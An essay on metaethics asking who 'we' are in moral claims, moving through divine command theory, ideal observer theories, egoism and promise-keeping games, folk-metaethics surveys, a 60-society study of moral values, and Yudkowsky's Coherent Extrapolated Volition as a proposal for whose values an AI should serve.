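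The correct answer depends on what the definition is for. If it is meant to report what people mean by moral terms, and they mean to claim that every possible agent would agree, then their moral claims are false if some possible agent would disagree. A definition meant to reform how people use moral terms can leave that claim out. It would be strange to give up a useful and well-supported statement about what humans have reason to discourage because a hypothetical agent would not be persuaded.

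The general definition should therefore allow several sets of truths, even though the Baby-eaters may then be making no mistake in their reasoning. Smith worried that disapproval would then be as arbitrary as his dislike of grinning. But he said he would readily get rid of that dislike if someone gave him a method and a motive, whereas few people would agree to stop caring what happens to the children. This concern may be an accident of human nature, but people asked to justify it would point to the children's suffering.

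## Would God's approval or self-interest serve better?

A definition that allows several sets of moral truths has to keep the word "we", and people will go on arguing about who belongs to the group and how to combine its members' reasons. A philosopher could avoid these arguments by considering only one party, which removes the need to count people or add up the strengths of their reasons. Many religious thinkers have chosen God, and egoists choose the person who is deciding what to do.

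### Euthyphro's gods

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father. The father had chained up a servant who had killed a man, and the servant died before the father learned from the religious authorities what to do with him. Euthyphro is sure the prosecution is pious. When Socrates asks him what piety is, he says it is whatever is dear to the gods.

Euthyphro's gods disagree, so appealing to them raises the same problem about who "we" are. Socrates points out that they quarrel, presumably about justice, since arithmetic or a pair of scales would settle a dispute about numbers or weights. Zeus chained up his father, Cronos, so punishing a father might please Zeus but not Cronos. The same act would then be both pious and impious. Socrates therefore suggests that the pious is what all the gods love, the impious is what they all hate, and whatever some love and others hate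 is both or neither. This is the "each of us" reading again, and it works no better for disagreements among the gods than it did for the divided estate.

Believing in only one god removes this difficulty but not the next one. Socrates asks whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Euthyphro says they love it because it is pious. But a thing is loved only because somebody loves it, just as a thing is carried only because somebody carries it. If the gods love pious acts for their piety, the acts must already be pious, so the gods' love can't make them pious.

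Philosophers now usually put the dilemma in terms of God's commands. If an act is right only because God commands it, cruelty would have been right if God had commanded it. If God commands an act because it is right, then God "discovers morality rather than inventing it", as John Arthur puts it in a remark quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Command Theory*. The medieval philosopher William of Ockham accepted that theft and adultery would be obligatory if God commanded them, though he seems to have thought this was only a logical possibility.

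The general definition raises the same question. Buck-passers say that kindness is good because there are reasons to favour it, and they can add that these reasons come from what kindness does for people. Fyfe is closer to Ockham, since on his theory cruelty would be good if people's desires were different enough.

### A loving God

Adams (1979) replies in *Divine Command Metaethics Modified Again* that wrongness is the property of being contrary to the commands of a *loving* God. A God who commanded cruelty for its own sake would not be loving, so it wouldn't be wrong to disobey him.

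Adams had earlier offered a theory of what some Jews and Christians mean by "wrong". In 1979 he modelled his theory on the discovery that water is H2O, which lets him say that believers and atheists are talking about the same thing. Anyone who understands the word knows roughly what role wrongness plays. People generally oppose acts they think wrong, and they count wrongness as a reason to do so. They also agree about many examples, such as torturing children for fun. Adams takes wrongness to be whatever property best fits this role, and he thinks that, given typical Christian beliefs, being contrary to a loving God's commands fits it best. If there is no such God, he says, wrongness is whatever the best remaining theory identifies. An atheist could therefore accept his account of the concept but identify wrongness in terms of people's reasons rather than God's commands.

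Appealing to God's commands rather than his approval also separates what is required from what is only good. God might approve of someone's giving away all her money without requiring it. Roman Catholic theology distinguishes God's commands from "counsels of perfection", which it is better to follow but not wrong to ignore, much as Mill separated duties from acts that people merely admire. Bass, in *Divine Command Theory without a Divine Commander*, agrees that this is an advantage of commands, because value comes in degrees, whereas an act either complies with a command or doesn't.

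But then love has to be good independently of what God chooses. Bass points out that if God could make malice good by deciding that it was, his good character wouldn't protect us, and a command to torture babies might be bad today and good tomorrow. Most recent defenders of the theory accept this, and use God's commands to explain obligation but some other theory to explain goodness. William Alston instead treats God himself as the standard of goodness, arguing that every explanation has to stop somewhere, at a general principle or at an individual. On this view, God doesn't answer to a higher law. But Bass asks why the creator couldn't have been "Clod", who is all-powerful and all-knowing but cruel, and it is hard to say what would be wrong with Clod without some prior idea of what is good.

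Adams does not get rid of "we" either. He says we should rely on our own actual moral feelings and convictions to decide which property wrongness is, and he admits to being guided by his own sense of which cases matter most. Eight years later, in *Divine Commands and the Social Nature of Obligation*, Adams (1987) classed his view among theories that ground obligation in social relationships, with God as the most important participant, which makes God a member of the group rather than a replacement for it.

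### Whose interpretation?

Even if God's commands settle what is wrong, people still have to find out what God has commanded. Adams says that a command must have been "issued, promulgated, or somehow revealed", and he lists several theories of how this happens. Some Christians look to the literal text of the Bible, Roman Catholics to the teaching authority of their Church, and Quakers to an "inner light". Others think that God speaks through everyone's moral feelings, including those of unbelievers. Adams doesn't choose between these theories, and other religions have more. People who hold different theories could easily disagree about, say, whether it is wrong to lend money at interest.

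The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard reply that secular moralists also have to choose among conflicting traditions. A believer can add that people of any religion or none may discover what God requires by thinking about it. This is fair, since relatives who disagree about a dead man's will don't show that he had no intentions. But the relatives still have to decide who gets the house, and a congregation still has to decide whose reading of scripture to follow, so counting only one party loses much of its practical advantage. In the biblical story, God commands Abraham to kill his son Isaac. Michael Boylan argues that if Abraham had done so, his neighbours would have had to judge him a murderer, since they couldn't tell whether he had heard a divine command or suffered a delusion.

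### An observer who need not exist

Roderick Firth suggested in 1952 that moral claims are about how an ideal observer would react. This observer knows every non-moral fact, is vividly aware of how everyone affected would experience things, and has no interests or passions that could distort his judgement. Firth thought a plausible description of such an observer would come close to describing God. But the observer needn't exist, just as physicists can say how a ball would roll on a frictionless surface even if no such surface exists.

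Bass argues that this theory has all the advantages of Adams's. Following Charles Taliaferro, he makes the observer loving and impartial, and says that an act is required if the observer would command it. A loving observer wouldn't command cruelty, for the same reason a loving God wouldn't. Bass thinks the theory assumes less because it leaves God out, although he concedes that this is no advantage for people who already believe in God on other grounds.

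Adams's main objection is that different loving Gods might issue different commands. He thinks, for example, that a loving God could have chosen different rules about euthanasia from the ones Adams believes are in force. There may then be no fact about what an ideal observer would command, whereas an actual God can choose. Bass replies that any loving observer would forbid killing a competent patient who wants to live. Where several rules are equally acceptable, there may be no need for a command, just as nobody needs a command about which honest trade to take up. If it would help for everyone to follow the same rule, people can choose one by majority vote, and the observer would endorse that. This seems a good reply, but somebody would still have to decide who gets a vote.

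A different worry is that Firth's observer is too remote from human beings. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, asks how we could know the observer's reactions, and why they should bind or motivate us. He prefers the "impartial spectator" of the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith. On this account, people learn to see themselves through their neighbours' eyes, notice that the neighbours are sometimes biased or misinformed, and begin to imagine a bystander who is neither. They do this because they want to deserve praise as well as receive it.

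People who build a spectator out of their own society's judgements may build its prejudices into him. Ben-Moshe admits that such a spectator might count only other slaveholders as "other people". He thinks a second, universal spectator emerges when people stop arbitrarily limiting who counts. But a slaveholder would deny that his limit is arbitrary, and we can't answer him by appealing to impartiality until we have decided whom to be impartial between.

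### What we should cause one another to want

Theists sometimes ask unbelievers where true goodness comes from, if not from God. Fyfe answers in *Answering the Theist's Moral Question* (2009), a post on his blog Atheist Ethicist. He first rejects the reply that evolution gave us a moral sense, because this doesn't explain what the sense is supposed to detect. Evolution also produced lions that kill the cubs when they take over a pride. He argues that true goodness and badness exist in any population whose members can alter one another's desires. The members could have evolved or been designed, and they could even be robots. They will have reasons to promote some desires and inhibit others, whether or not anyone is watching.

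A reader called piahwef thought this useful but doubted that it would satisfy theists, who usually want a universal and necessary morality. Fyfe can't give them that, and Adams can't always do so either if a loving God could have chosen different rules about euthanasia.

In the same post, Fyfe separates two uses of "should" that people tend to confuse when they base morality on self-interest. In one sense, a man who has abused a child should then kill her, because that makes him harder to convict. This "should" only connects a means with an end. Fyfe thinks morality begins when people ask what they should cause one another to want.

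### The promise game

Suppose Ana has promised to send Ben wool, and Ben has promised to send Ana grain, on boats that pass each other at night. Each gains 3 if both keep their promises and 1 if both break them. If only one breaks their promise, that person gains 5 and the other gets 0.

If Ben sends the grain, Ana gets 3 by sending her wool and 5 by keeping it. If he doesn't, she gets 0 by sending it and 1 by keeping it. She therefore does better by breaking her promise, whatever Ben does. But she also does better if Ben keeps his, whatever she does. So she has reason to break promises and reason to promote promise-keeping in Ben. He is in the same position, and if both do what is best for themselves, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had kept their promises.

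If only Ana's interests count, it is good when she breaks a promise to Ben and bad when he breaks one to her, although they do the same thing. The verdicts are reversed if only Ben's interests count. Egoism avoids the question of who "we" are, but Ana and Ben can no longer use "good" to settle anything between them. If "we" means the two of them, both have reason to prefer a practice of keeping promises to one of breaking them. Ana can accept this and still have a reason to break her own promises while Ben keeps his.

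Thomas Hobbes thought the solution was a government. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that where nobody enforces agreements, whoever does their part first has no assurance that the other will follow. A penalty of more than 2 would change Ana's mind if it were certain. With a penalty of 3, breaking the agreement alone would bring her 2 instead of 5, and breaking it when Ben also did would leave her with −2, which is worse than 0. If the authorities caught only half of all offenders, the penalty would have to be more than 4.

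Hobbes also answered a character he called the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever he would benefit. Hobbes said that nobody survives without allies, and that the Foole can't count on his allies not noticing that he breaks agreements. If Ana gains 2 by cheating Ben but then loses two later partners, and so earns 1 instead of 3 each time, she ends up 2 worse off. This is good advice for someone who has to go on living among the people she cheats, but it is less convincing for someone who is certain to get away with it.

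David Gauthier wanted an answer that didn't depend on punishment. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that self-interested people would choose to become conditional keepers, who keep their promises to those they expect to do the same. This can benefit them if people are moderately good at judging one another. Suppose half the people in a port are conditional keepers and half always break their promises. Two conditional keepers recognise each other 80 per cent of the time and otherwise both break. A breaker fools a conditional keeper 20 per cent of the time and otherwise gets a payoff of 1. If people meet at random, conditional keepers average 1.7 and breakers 1.4. If breakers could fool conditional keepers 40 per cent of the time, breakers would average 1.8 and conditional keepers 1.6.

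Critics reply that Ana would do best to seem like a conditional keeper and then break her promise. Gauthier held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Many philosophers doubt this, because a person might benefit from becoming someone who carries out insane threats, but carrying one out would still be insane. The aversion to promise-breaking that Fyfe wants people to promote avoids this problem, because it makes breaking a promise unpleasant for those who have it, even if nobody punishes them.

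### People with nothing to offer

Hobbes and Gauthier give Ana reasons to deal fairly with people who can help or harm her, but not with someone born with a disability so severe that he will never trade or retaliate. Gauthier acknowledged that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage.

Self-interested bargainers might insure one another against accidents, but an adult has no need to insure herself against being born disabled. Parents could bargain on a disabled child's behalf, but the child's protection would then depend on having parents who love him and have something to offer. Gauthier wanted a morality that didn't rely on affection. The child's reasons can count under the general definition whether or not he is useful to anyone, though other people's reasons may still outweigh them.

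### Wanting things for other people

Marks, whose amoralist advice is to act on one's considered desires, says it is a fallacy to infer that a theory based on desires is egoistic because people who follow it always act on their own desires. People's beliefs are always their own too, but people aren't always thinking about themselves. A desire is egoistic only if it is for one's own welfare. Someone's deepest desire might be to end starvation no matter what she had to give up, while someone else might just want to build flying machines.

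Fyfe's theory differs from egoism in a second way, because it judges even an unselfish desire by its effects on everyone.

The promise game can still arise when people's desires are unselfish. Ana may want grain for a hospital in her town, and Ben may want wool for an orphanage in his. If each cares only about their own cause, the numbers could be the same, and each would have an unselfish reason to cheat the other.

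### Why should I care?

Suppose Ben's grain has arrived, Ana is emigrating tomorrow, and she will never be found out. She agrees that people generally have reason to condemn what she is about to do. Why should she care?

If she is asking whether she morally ought to send the wool, she has already accepted the answer. She may instead be asking what sending it would do for her, and Fyfe concedes that the answer may be "nothing". People could still condemn her if they found out, but that might not change her. Jon Newman, who had read Fyfe's book, commented on the 2009 post that people often become more stubborn when condemned.

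God could give Ana a reason by punishing her, as Hobbes's government would, except that God would catch everyone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the complaint that someone who behaves well only to avoid punishment is morally immature. Some defenders answer, with Augustine, that people can be happy only if they love God, and through him love everything else in the right way. This motive is more attractive, but it also appeals to Ana's happiness. Adams thinks that God inspires "devotion and/or fear", but somebody could believe in God and feel neither. The impartial spectator can move Ana if she wants to deserve other people's good opinion, as most people do, but she may not want that.

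Egoism offers the easiest answer to Ana, because it never requires anyone to act against their own interest. But it can't support the claim that she has wronged Ben, only the claim that he is worse off. The "we" definitions can support Ben's complaint without assuming a God or a perfect observer. But anyone who uses them has to specify who "we" are, and the definitions may give Ana no reason to take the complaint seriously.

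How serious this problem is depends on whether a moral claim must give the person it criticises a reason. If it must, a "we" definition needs something like Michael Smith's argument that every rational agent has reason to help and not to interfere. If it need not, it can be true that Ana acted wrongly even if nothing anyone could say would get the wool onto the boat.

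## What do ordinary speakers mean, and how far do societies agree?

Mackie and Finlay disagree about how often people mean their moral claims absolutely. Philosophers on both sides have relied largely on their own sense of how people talk, but since the early 2000s psychologists have surveyed non-philosophers on the question. Anthropologists have also searched accounts of many societies for things that people everywhere praise. The surveys are evidence about whom "we" covers in ordinary moral talk, and the anthropological records are evidence about how often a definition that counts everybody's reasons could give a clear answer.

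### Is the other person mistaken?

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and matters of taste. The students rated how strongly they agreed with each statement and marked it as true, false or an opinion. For each student, the experimenters then picked five statements the student felt strongly about, two of them ethical, and said that somebody else disagreed. They asked whether the other person was surely mistaken or whether it was possible that neither of them was mistaken.

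A student who called a statement true or false and thought the person who disagreed was mistaken scored 3, the most objectivist score. A student who called it an opinion and thought neither of them had to be mistaken scored 1, and mixed answers scored 2. The averages were 2.91 for facts, 2.56 for ethics, 2.00 for conventions and 1.34 for taste. In a second experiment, 76 students said whether there could be a correct answer, instead of choosing between "true", "false" and "opinion". Ethical statements averaged 2.60, about the same as factual ones, and 70 per cent of the answers about them got the top score.

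These averages combine very different results for individual statements. In the first experiment, 61 per cent of the students marked as true the statement that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad. Only 2 per cent did so for a statement permitting abortion, although on average the students mildly agreed with it. The later stage used only statements that a student felt strongly about, so the high scores probably come more from the statement about robbery than from the one about abortion.

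Students also distinguished between wrong acts and good ones. They agreed that anonymous donations to charity are good almost as strongly as they agreed that robbing the bank is bad, but only 36 per cent marked the statement about donations as true. Beebe reports that Goodwin and Darley confirmed the difference in 2012, finding that people treated condemnations of wrongdoing as more objective than praise of good acts. This fits Mill's view that people may demand that others do their duty but can only encourage them to be generous.

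However, the researchers may have misread what students meant by "true". In the first experiment, 86 per cent of students also marked as true a statement about driving on the left, and nobody thinks the correct side of the road is independent of human decisions. A student who says it is true that robbery is bad could likewise think that her society's rules make it true.

Goodwin and Darley also asked the students what supported their ethical beliefs. Those who cited God, or said that every good person on earth holds these beliefs, gave more objectivist answers. Those who said that society couldn't survive unless its citizens held these beliefs also did, which surprised the researchers, though this effect was weak once they allowed for the other answers. That justification is fairly close to the general definition, so the result is slight evidence that people can base morality on what a society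 needs without regarding morality as a matter of opinion.

### A classmate, a warrior and an extraterrestrial

If two New Yorkers disagree about whether January is a winter month, one of them is wrong, but a New Yorker and an Australian who disagree about it can both be right. In *Folk Moral Relativism*, Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011) use the seasons to explain why earlier studies might have made people look more objectivist than they are. Participants in those studies may have assumed that both parties to a moral disagreement belonged to their own society.

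To test this, they asked 223 students at Baruch College in New York about two crimes. In one, a man kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive. In the other, which resembles the samurai's sword tests, a man called Dylan tries out an expensive new knife on a random passer-by. In each case, a classmate thinks the act is wrong and someone else thinks it is permissible. Depending on the participant, this other person was Sam, an ordinary student at their college; a Mamilon, a member of an invented warrior tribe in the Amazon; or a Pentar, an extraterrestrial who cares nothing for love or friendship and wants the universe to contain as many equilateral pentagons as possible.

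Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that at least one of the two had to be wrong. The average was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. The same pattern appeared among 151 students in Singapore, though the effect was much smaller. When 61 students in Charleston, South Carolina, judged all three cases, they still gave different answers, so they apparently saw no inconsistency in that.

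The students weren't generally reluctant to call people from other cultures mistaken. At Duke University, participants averaged 5.5 when a Mamilon held a belief such as that Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter, but only 3.3 when he saw nothing wrong with an act such as robbing the Red Cross to pay for a second holiday. In another study, it made little difference overall whether the wrongdoer was American or Algerian, but it still mattered who was judging him. This fits Dreier's theory, which ties a moral claim to the outlook of the person making it, better than a theory on which the wrongdoer's own society determines whether he did wrong. It also looks rather like the way Lewis's speaker retreats from all mankind to smaller groups.

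But the averages don't describe a typical participant very well. In the original study, the answers about the Mamilon had a standard deviation of about 2, roughly what students would produce by picking numbers from 1 to 7 at random. The students clearly disagreed with one another, though they probably weren't picking at random, since the averages moved in a regular way.

The Pentar is also a doubtful test of relativism. A participant might think that a being who cares only about pentagons isn't talking about morality, in which case the Pentar and the classmate aren't contradicting each other. As Dogramaci pointed out about ancient Aztecs, that doesn't make the truth of either claim relative. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, changed the design and varied whether the alien could understand the harmful action. Objectivist answers became common again. Perhaps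 some earlier participants were excusing the Pentar for not grasping what had happened to the child, and had no opinion about whether morality was different for him.

Another result is hard to reconcile with simple relativism. Sarkissian and colleagues asked some students whether either the Mamilon or the classmate had to be incorrect about a wrong such as the robbery, and asked others whether one of them had to lack good reason for his belief. Students tended to reject the claim that one had to be incorrect (2.9) but leaned towards agreeing that one had to lack good reason (4.4). Yet if the Mamilon's belief is true by his society's standards, and he knows those standards, he seems to have good reason for it.

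### Did the participants understand the question?

In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) list ten common flaws in earlier studies. One is that people who think a society's beliefs settle its moral questions will say that when two members of the same society disagree, one must be mistaken, just as an objectivist would. Another is that people may answer the moral question itself when researchers want to know what kind of question it is.

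The researchers first explained the difference between a moral judgement and a claim about the nature of morality, and tested whether participants understood it. Participants then chose between theories of morality, between metaphors (moral facts as discoveries, divine commandments, inventions or illusions) and between comparisons with fields such as mathematics and personal taste. They also judged disagreements, both in general and about particular statements. Anyone who said that one of two disagreeing people from the same culture had to be wrong then considered two people from different cultures, each of whom agreed with most people in their own culture. The researchers classed the answer as cultural relativism if the participant said that both of these people were right.

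The researchers surveyed 172 Americans and excluded 55 who had rushed, failed checks or copied explanations from the internet. Among the remaining 117, 77 per cent of answers to the general tasks and 89 per cent of answers about particular statements were anti-realist, meaning they denied that moral claims are true independently of what people think. Half the participants gave consistently anti-realist answers, and nobody gave consistently realist ones. The most common view was cultural relativism in the general tasks (36 per cent of answers) and, for particular statements, the view that each individual's beliefs determine whether a moral claim is true (42 per cent).

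Pölzler and Wright then rescored their data in the older way, counting "one of them is wrong" as realist whenever the two people came from the same culture. The realist share of answers about particular statements rose from 11 to 40 per cent. So some of the objectivism in earlier studies was probably cultural relativism that the researchers couldn't detect.

Their figures also need caution. Only 35 per cent of the participating college students correctly sorted all 14 practice sentences at the first attempt, even after reading the explanation. In the task about theories, four of the six options were anti-realist, so guessing would have produced about 67 per cent anti-realist answers, and the actual figure was 68. Guessing can't easily explain the figures of 76 to 86 per cent in the other general tasks. The statements covered marital infidelity and the death penalty but nothing as extreme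 as murder or rape, and the researchers accept that this may have reduced the number of realist answers. They also accept that the results may not apply to people who haven't just been made to think about metaethics, or to people outside the West.

Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, raise a more basic worry, that all of this research relies on participants interpreting the questions as the researchers intended. Moss and colleagues (2025) note that the researchers themselves have used terms inconsistently, with different teams using "objectivism", "realism" and "absolutism" for the same position, and the same word for different positions.

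The finding that has held up best is that people's answers vary. Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo, in *Exploring Metaethical Commitments*, also report that judgements depend on the moral claim and on whether the people who disagree are alike. *Rational learners and metaethics* (2020) suggests that this is because people take widespread agreement as evidence that a claim is universally true, as they did in its experiments. Those who gave up universal truth mostly still regarded highly unusual positions as mistaken, rather than concluding that every opinion was as good as any other. For such people, "we" may mean a large group that can ignore a few eccentrics, like Lewis's people on distant islands.

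This evidence counts equally against the claim that ordinary moral words always refer to every rational agent and the claim that they always refer to the speaker's own society. It is less relevant to the general definition, because the researchers asked whether moral truth depends on what people believe, not on what they have reason to promote. Pölzler and Wright offered no option for a view like Fyfe's, that wrongness depends on what people want but not on what they think is wrong.

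A better survey could not settle what is right either. Even if every student in New York and Singapore decided that Dylan and his critics could both be correct, the passer-by would have just as much reason to object to being stabbed.

### What 60 societies praise

Matthew Fuller asked Fyfe for social science data, and might have welcomed a study like *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019). It tests a theory that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will consider seven kinds of behaviour good: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's property.

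The researchers took a standard sample of 60 societies from a large archive of ethnographies, which are anthropologists' accounts of societies they have lived in. The societies came from six regions and were selected to be as independent of one another as possible. The researchers searched by subject heading and keyword and found 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 paragraphs the first two had marked as relevant, and all three discussed their differences until they agreed.

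The behaviour was considered good in 961 of the 962 observations. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. Seven other passages recorded that the Chuuk approve of respecting property.

| Behaviour | Societies with a record of approval (out of 60) | Observations of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | 218 |
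| Helping kin | 47 | 214 |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 127 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 | 151 |
| Deferring to superiors | 35 | 133 |
| Being brave | 32 | 101 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 | 17 |

The researchers found evidence for 264 of the 420 possible combinations of society and behaviour, or 63 per cent, and they don't know what people thought in the other 156. Many of these gaps probably reflect what anthropologists happened to write down, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive also had evidence for more of the seven behaviours. But the gap for fairness is serious, because only nine societies had a record of approving the division of disputed resources. Before discussion, the coders also agreed about fairness little more often than they would have by chance, mainly because the third coder had counted sharing of every kind.

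The near-unanimous result is also less surprising than it looks. The archive's heading for ethics lists loyalty, courage and filial piety as examples of virtues, so a search under that heading was likely to find passages praising them. Under the coding instructions, a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. Still, a society that despised courage or admired people for neglecting their parents would have been remarkable enough for an anthropologist to report, and the researchers found none.

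Several commentators thought the paper left out much of morality. The psychologist Paul Bloom gave the examples of sex, the treatment of the dead and punching a stranger in the face. Curry and colleagues replied that people judge violence by its context. They predict that people will condemn battery, approve of punishment and self-defence, and regard some harm in conflicts between groups as morally neutral. If that last prediction is right, the shared rules give outsiders rather little protection.

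### Whose group, and whose property?

In Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*, Curry says "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code." The paper supports a narrower claim, because its categories don't specify who is owed help or respect. Its examples of helping one's group include giving members preferential treatment and going to war to defend them. Its examples of respecting property include not stealing, "from your group at least". Two neighbouring peoples could therefore both condemn theft and still raid each other's cattle.

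Earlier surveys that Curry and colleagues collected suggest that loyalty weakens as the group grows. Researchers rated loyalty to the local community as moderate or stronger in 77 of 83 societies (93 per cent), and loyalty to the wider society as moderate or stronger in 60 of 84 (71 per cent).

Curry and colleagues also noticed that societies differed over who could own what, including whether people could own one another. A planter and an abolitionist who both respect property would count as agreeing in the study, even if they disagree about whether a man who helps a slave escape is a thief.

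The records contain little about what people do when two of these values conflict. The researchers found 18 passages describing such conflicts, nine of them between family and group, but couldn't measure how societies resolved them. They had the impression that some societies put family first and others the group, and that some insisted on revenge where others preferred to keep the peace. Older data fit this impression, since custom prescribed revenge in 48 of the 80 societies in one survey.

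People within a single tradition can also rank these values differently. In his comment on the paper, David Wong recalls that Confucius said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi told sons to follow what is right rather than their fathers. Both presumably valued filial piety and disapproved of theft, but that agreement doesn't settle whether the son should report his father.

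### Approval and reasons

Even if everyone approved of the same things, that wouldn't prove that everyone had reason to promote them. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, who also commented on the paper, argue that people support some rules that leave everyone worse off, such as bans on selling kidneys, which they say prevent exchanges that would benefit both sides. They also describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another to earn a sum of money. The player who did more work thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. Both approved of fairness, but each had a selfish reason to promote a different version of it.

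Approval of a practice is still some evidence that there is reason to promote it. People who live with a practice for generations usually learn something about its effects, so if nearly every society praises helping kin, doing so probably benefits more than a few people. The evidence is weaker for deferring to superiors, because an anthropologist who reports that a people respect their chiefs may have relied mostly on what the chiefs said.

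The theory behind the study counts deference as cooperation because it lets people settle a dispute without fighting. Suppose two herders want to use the same well. If they fight, each loses 5. If the weaker herder gives way, he gets nothing and the stronger gains 10. If they take turns, each gains 5. The weaker herder has good reason to give way rather than fight, and to teach his sons to do the same. An anthropologist would correctly report that both families praise deference, but the weaker family has more reason to promote taking turns than deference.

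## Whose values should an AI system serve?

Suppose the two herders' families share an AI system that manages the well, and its maker promises that it follows human values. When deciding whose goats drink first, the system could favour the stronger family or make the families take turns, and either decision would fit the phrase "human values". *Justice After Identity* (2026), a paper about large language models, objects that this phrase obscures how much people disagree, within and between cultures, about which values should govern their common life. A system can reflect what most people value and still burden a minority heavily.

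AI researchers use the term "alignment" for the problem of making an AI system behave consistently with human intentions, preferences or values. A speaker can leave "we" vague and let the context fill it in, but designers who want a machine to act on our values have to decide who "we" are, or they will build in an answer without noticing.

### What we would want if we knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who invented the Baby-eaters, also made the best-known proposal about whom an AI should serve. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he suggested that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should work out what humanity would want under better conditions and then act on it.

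Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who must choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A respects his decision. In Yudkowsky's terms, though, Fred's volition is for box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was.

To extrapolate the volition of all humankind, the AI would model people's minds and predict what they would want if they were changed in four ways. They would know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes. They would think faster, and so find better ways of getting what they want. They would be more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified by his plan if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. Finally, people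 would have "grown up farther together", so the AI would predict how they would influence one another, instead of what each would conclude alone.

Yudkowsky's proposal is another form of idealisation, but it covers only the humans now alive, whereas Michael Smith (1994) required convergence among all possible agents. Yudkowsky looks for wishes that many people strongly share and few strongly oppose, and he calls such agreement coherence. It depends on how strong the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a slight, confused preference among 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10 per cent.

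He also thought the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would greatly value cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a fairly good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. Before he published the essay, Yudkowsky came to doubt that these rules belonged in the AI's starting instructions. If every change required a compromise, people might never manage to replace what the programmers first wrote.

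He wanted people to be able to replace the extrapolation because he distrusted any list of principles that programmers might write. He expected that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. He therefore meant the extrapolation only as an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for finding out what people want next, which might be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal on a reference website, gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to arrange glorious deaths in battle.

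People's wishes might not cohere even after all this. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything in the required sense, and says the AI should then shut down safely instead of guessing. According to Arbital, disagreement on some topics would do no harm. Nearly everyone might want the AI not to turn them into paperclips, but still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then protect people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings.

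Yudkowsky had some hope of wider agreement because he thought hatreds tend to cancel out. He says Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, but Gandhi loved everyone, so wishes like his add up. This is plausible when the two groups are similar in size. It is less reassuring for a small minority that nearly everyone else dislikes, as in the case Shaun put to Fyfe, because the minority's wishes may be too few to cancel the majority's.

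Nobody knows how to carry out such an extrapolation. Yudkowsky said he was describing what he wanted an AI to do, not how to build one, and Arbital advises against trying it with the first very advanced AI. The proposal is still useful for testing definitions of "we", because Yudkowsky and his critics had to say whom it should include.

### Everyone alive, and nobody else

Yudkowsky included all living humans because he thought programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. He supported this with a thought experiment in which al-Qaeda programmers, capable and cautious enough to build a superintelligence, ask what advice they would give an American atheist who was building one. They would like to tell him to follow the Qur'an, but he would ignore them. The best advice he might accept is to distrust his present beliefs and consult the whole world, since he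 would never agree to consult only Muslims. He would give them the same advice, so Yudkowsky thought both sides should take it.

The argument is quite persuasive for people who fear that they may be wrong. It gives less support for taking "the whole world" to mean the people alive today. The terrorists might just as well advise the atheist to include people from past generations, many of whom were devout, and he might ask them to include future generations, whom he expects to be less religious.

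Arbital gives several reasons for leaving out other mammals. If people ought to care about animals, they will presumably discover this when the AI extrapolates their wishes, and they can then protect animals without giving them a vote. The extrapolated wishes of a wasp or a wolf might also be alarming. Animals won't withdraw political support from the project if its designers leave them out, and the dead, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, can't object either.

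Small children and isolated tribes who have never heard of AI can't withdraw their support either, but Arbital includes them. The stated reasons are that ignoring powerless people who are alive would be worse behaviour than ignoring those who are dead, that they will live in the future the AI shapes, and that their relatives might take offence. These are good reasons, but most of them also apply to a chimpanzee, which will live in that future and may have human friends who would take offence. Designers could leave out the isolated tribes if they cared only about political support, but they would find it hard to leave out the chimpanzee if they cared only about treating the powerless decently.

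Yudkowsky would let the extrapolated majority decide whether to include chimpanzees later. He would also let it decide what to do about infants, because a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, and an AI that developed each baby's own desires might turn the baby into something very strange. As on Rorty's account, those included at the start would decide whom else to include.

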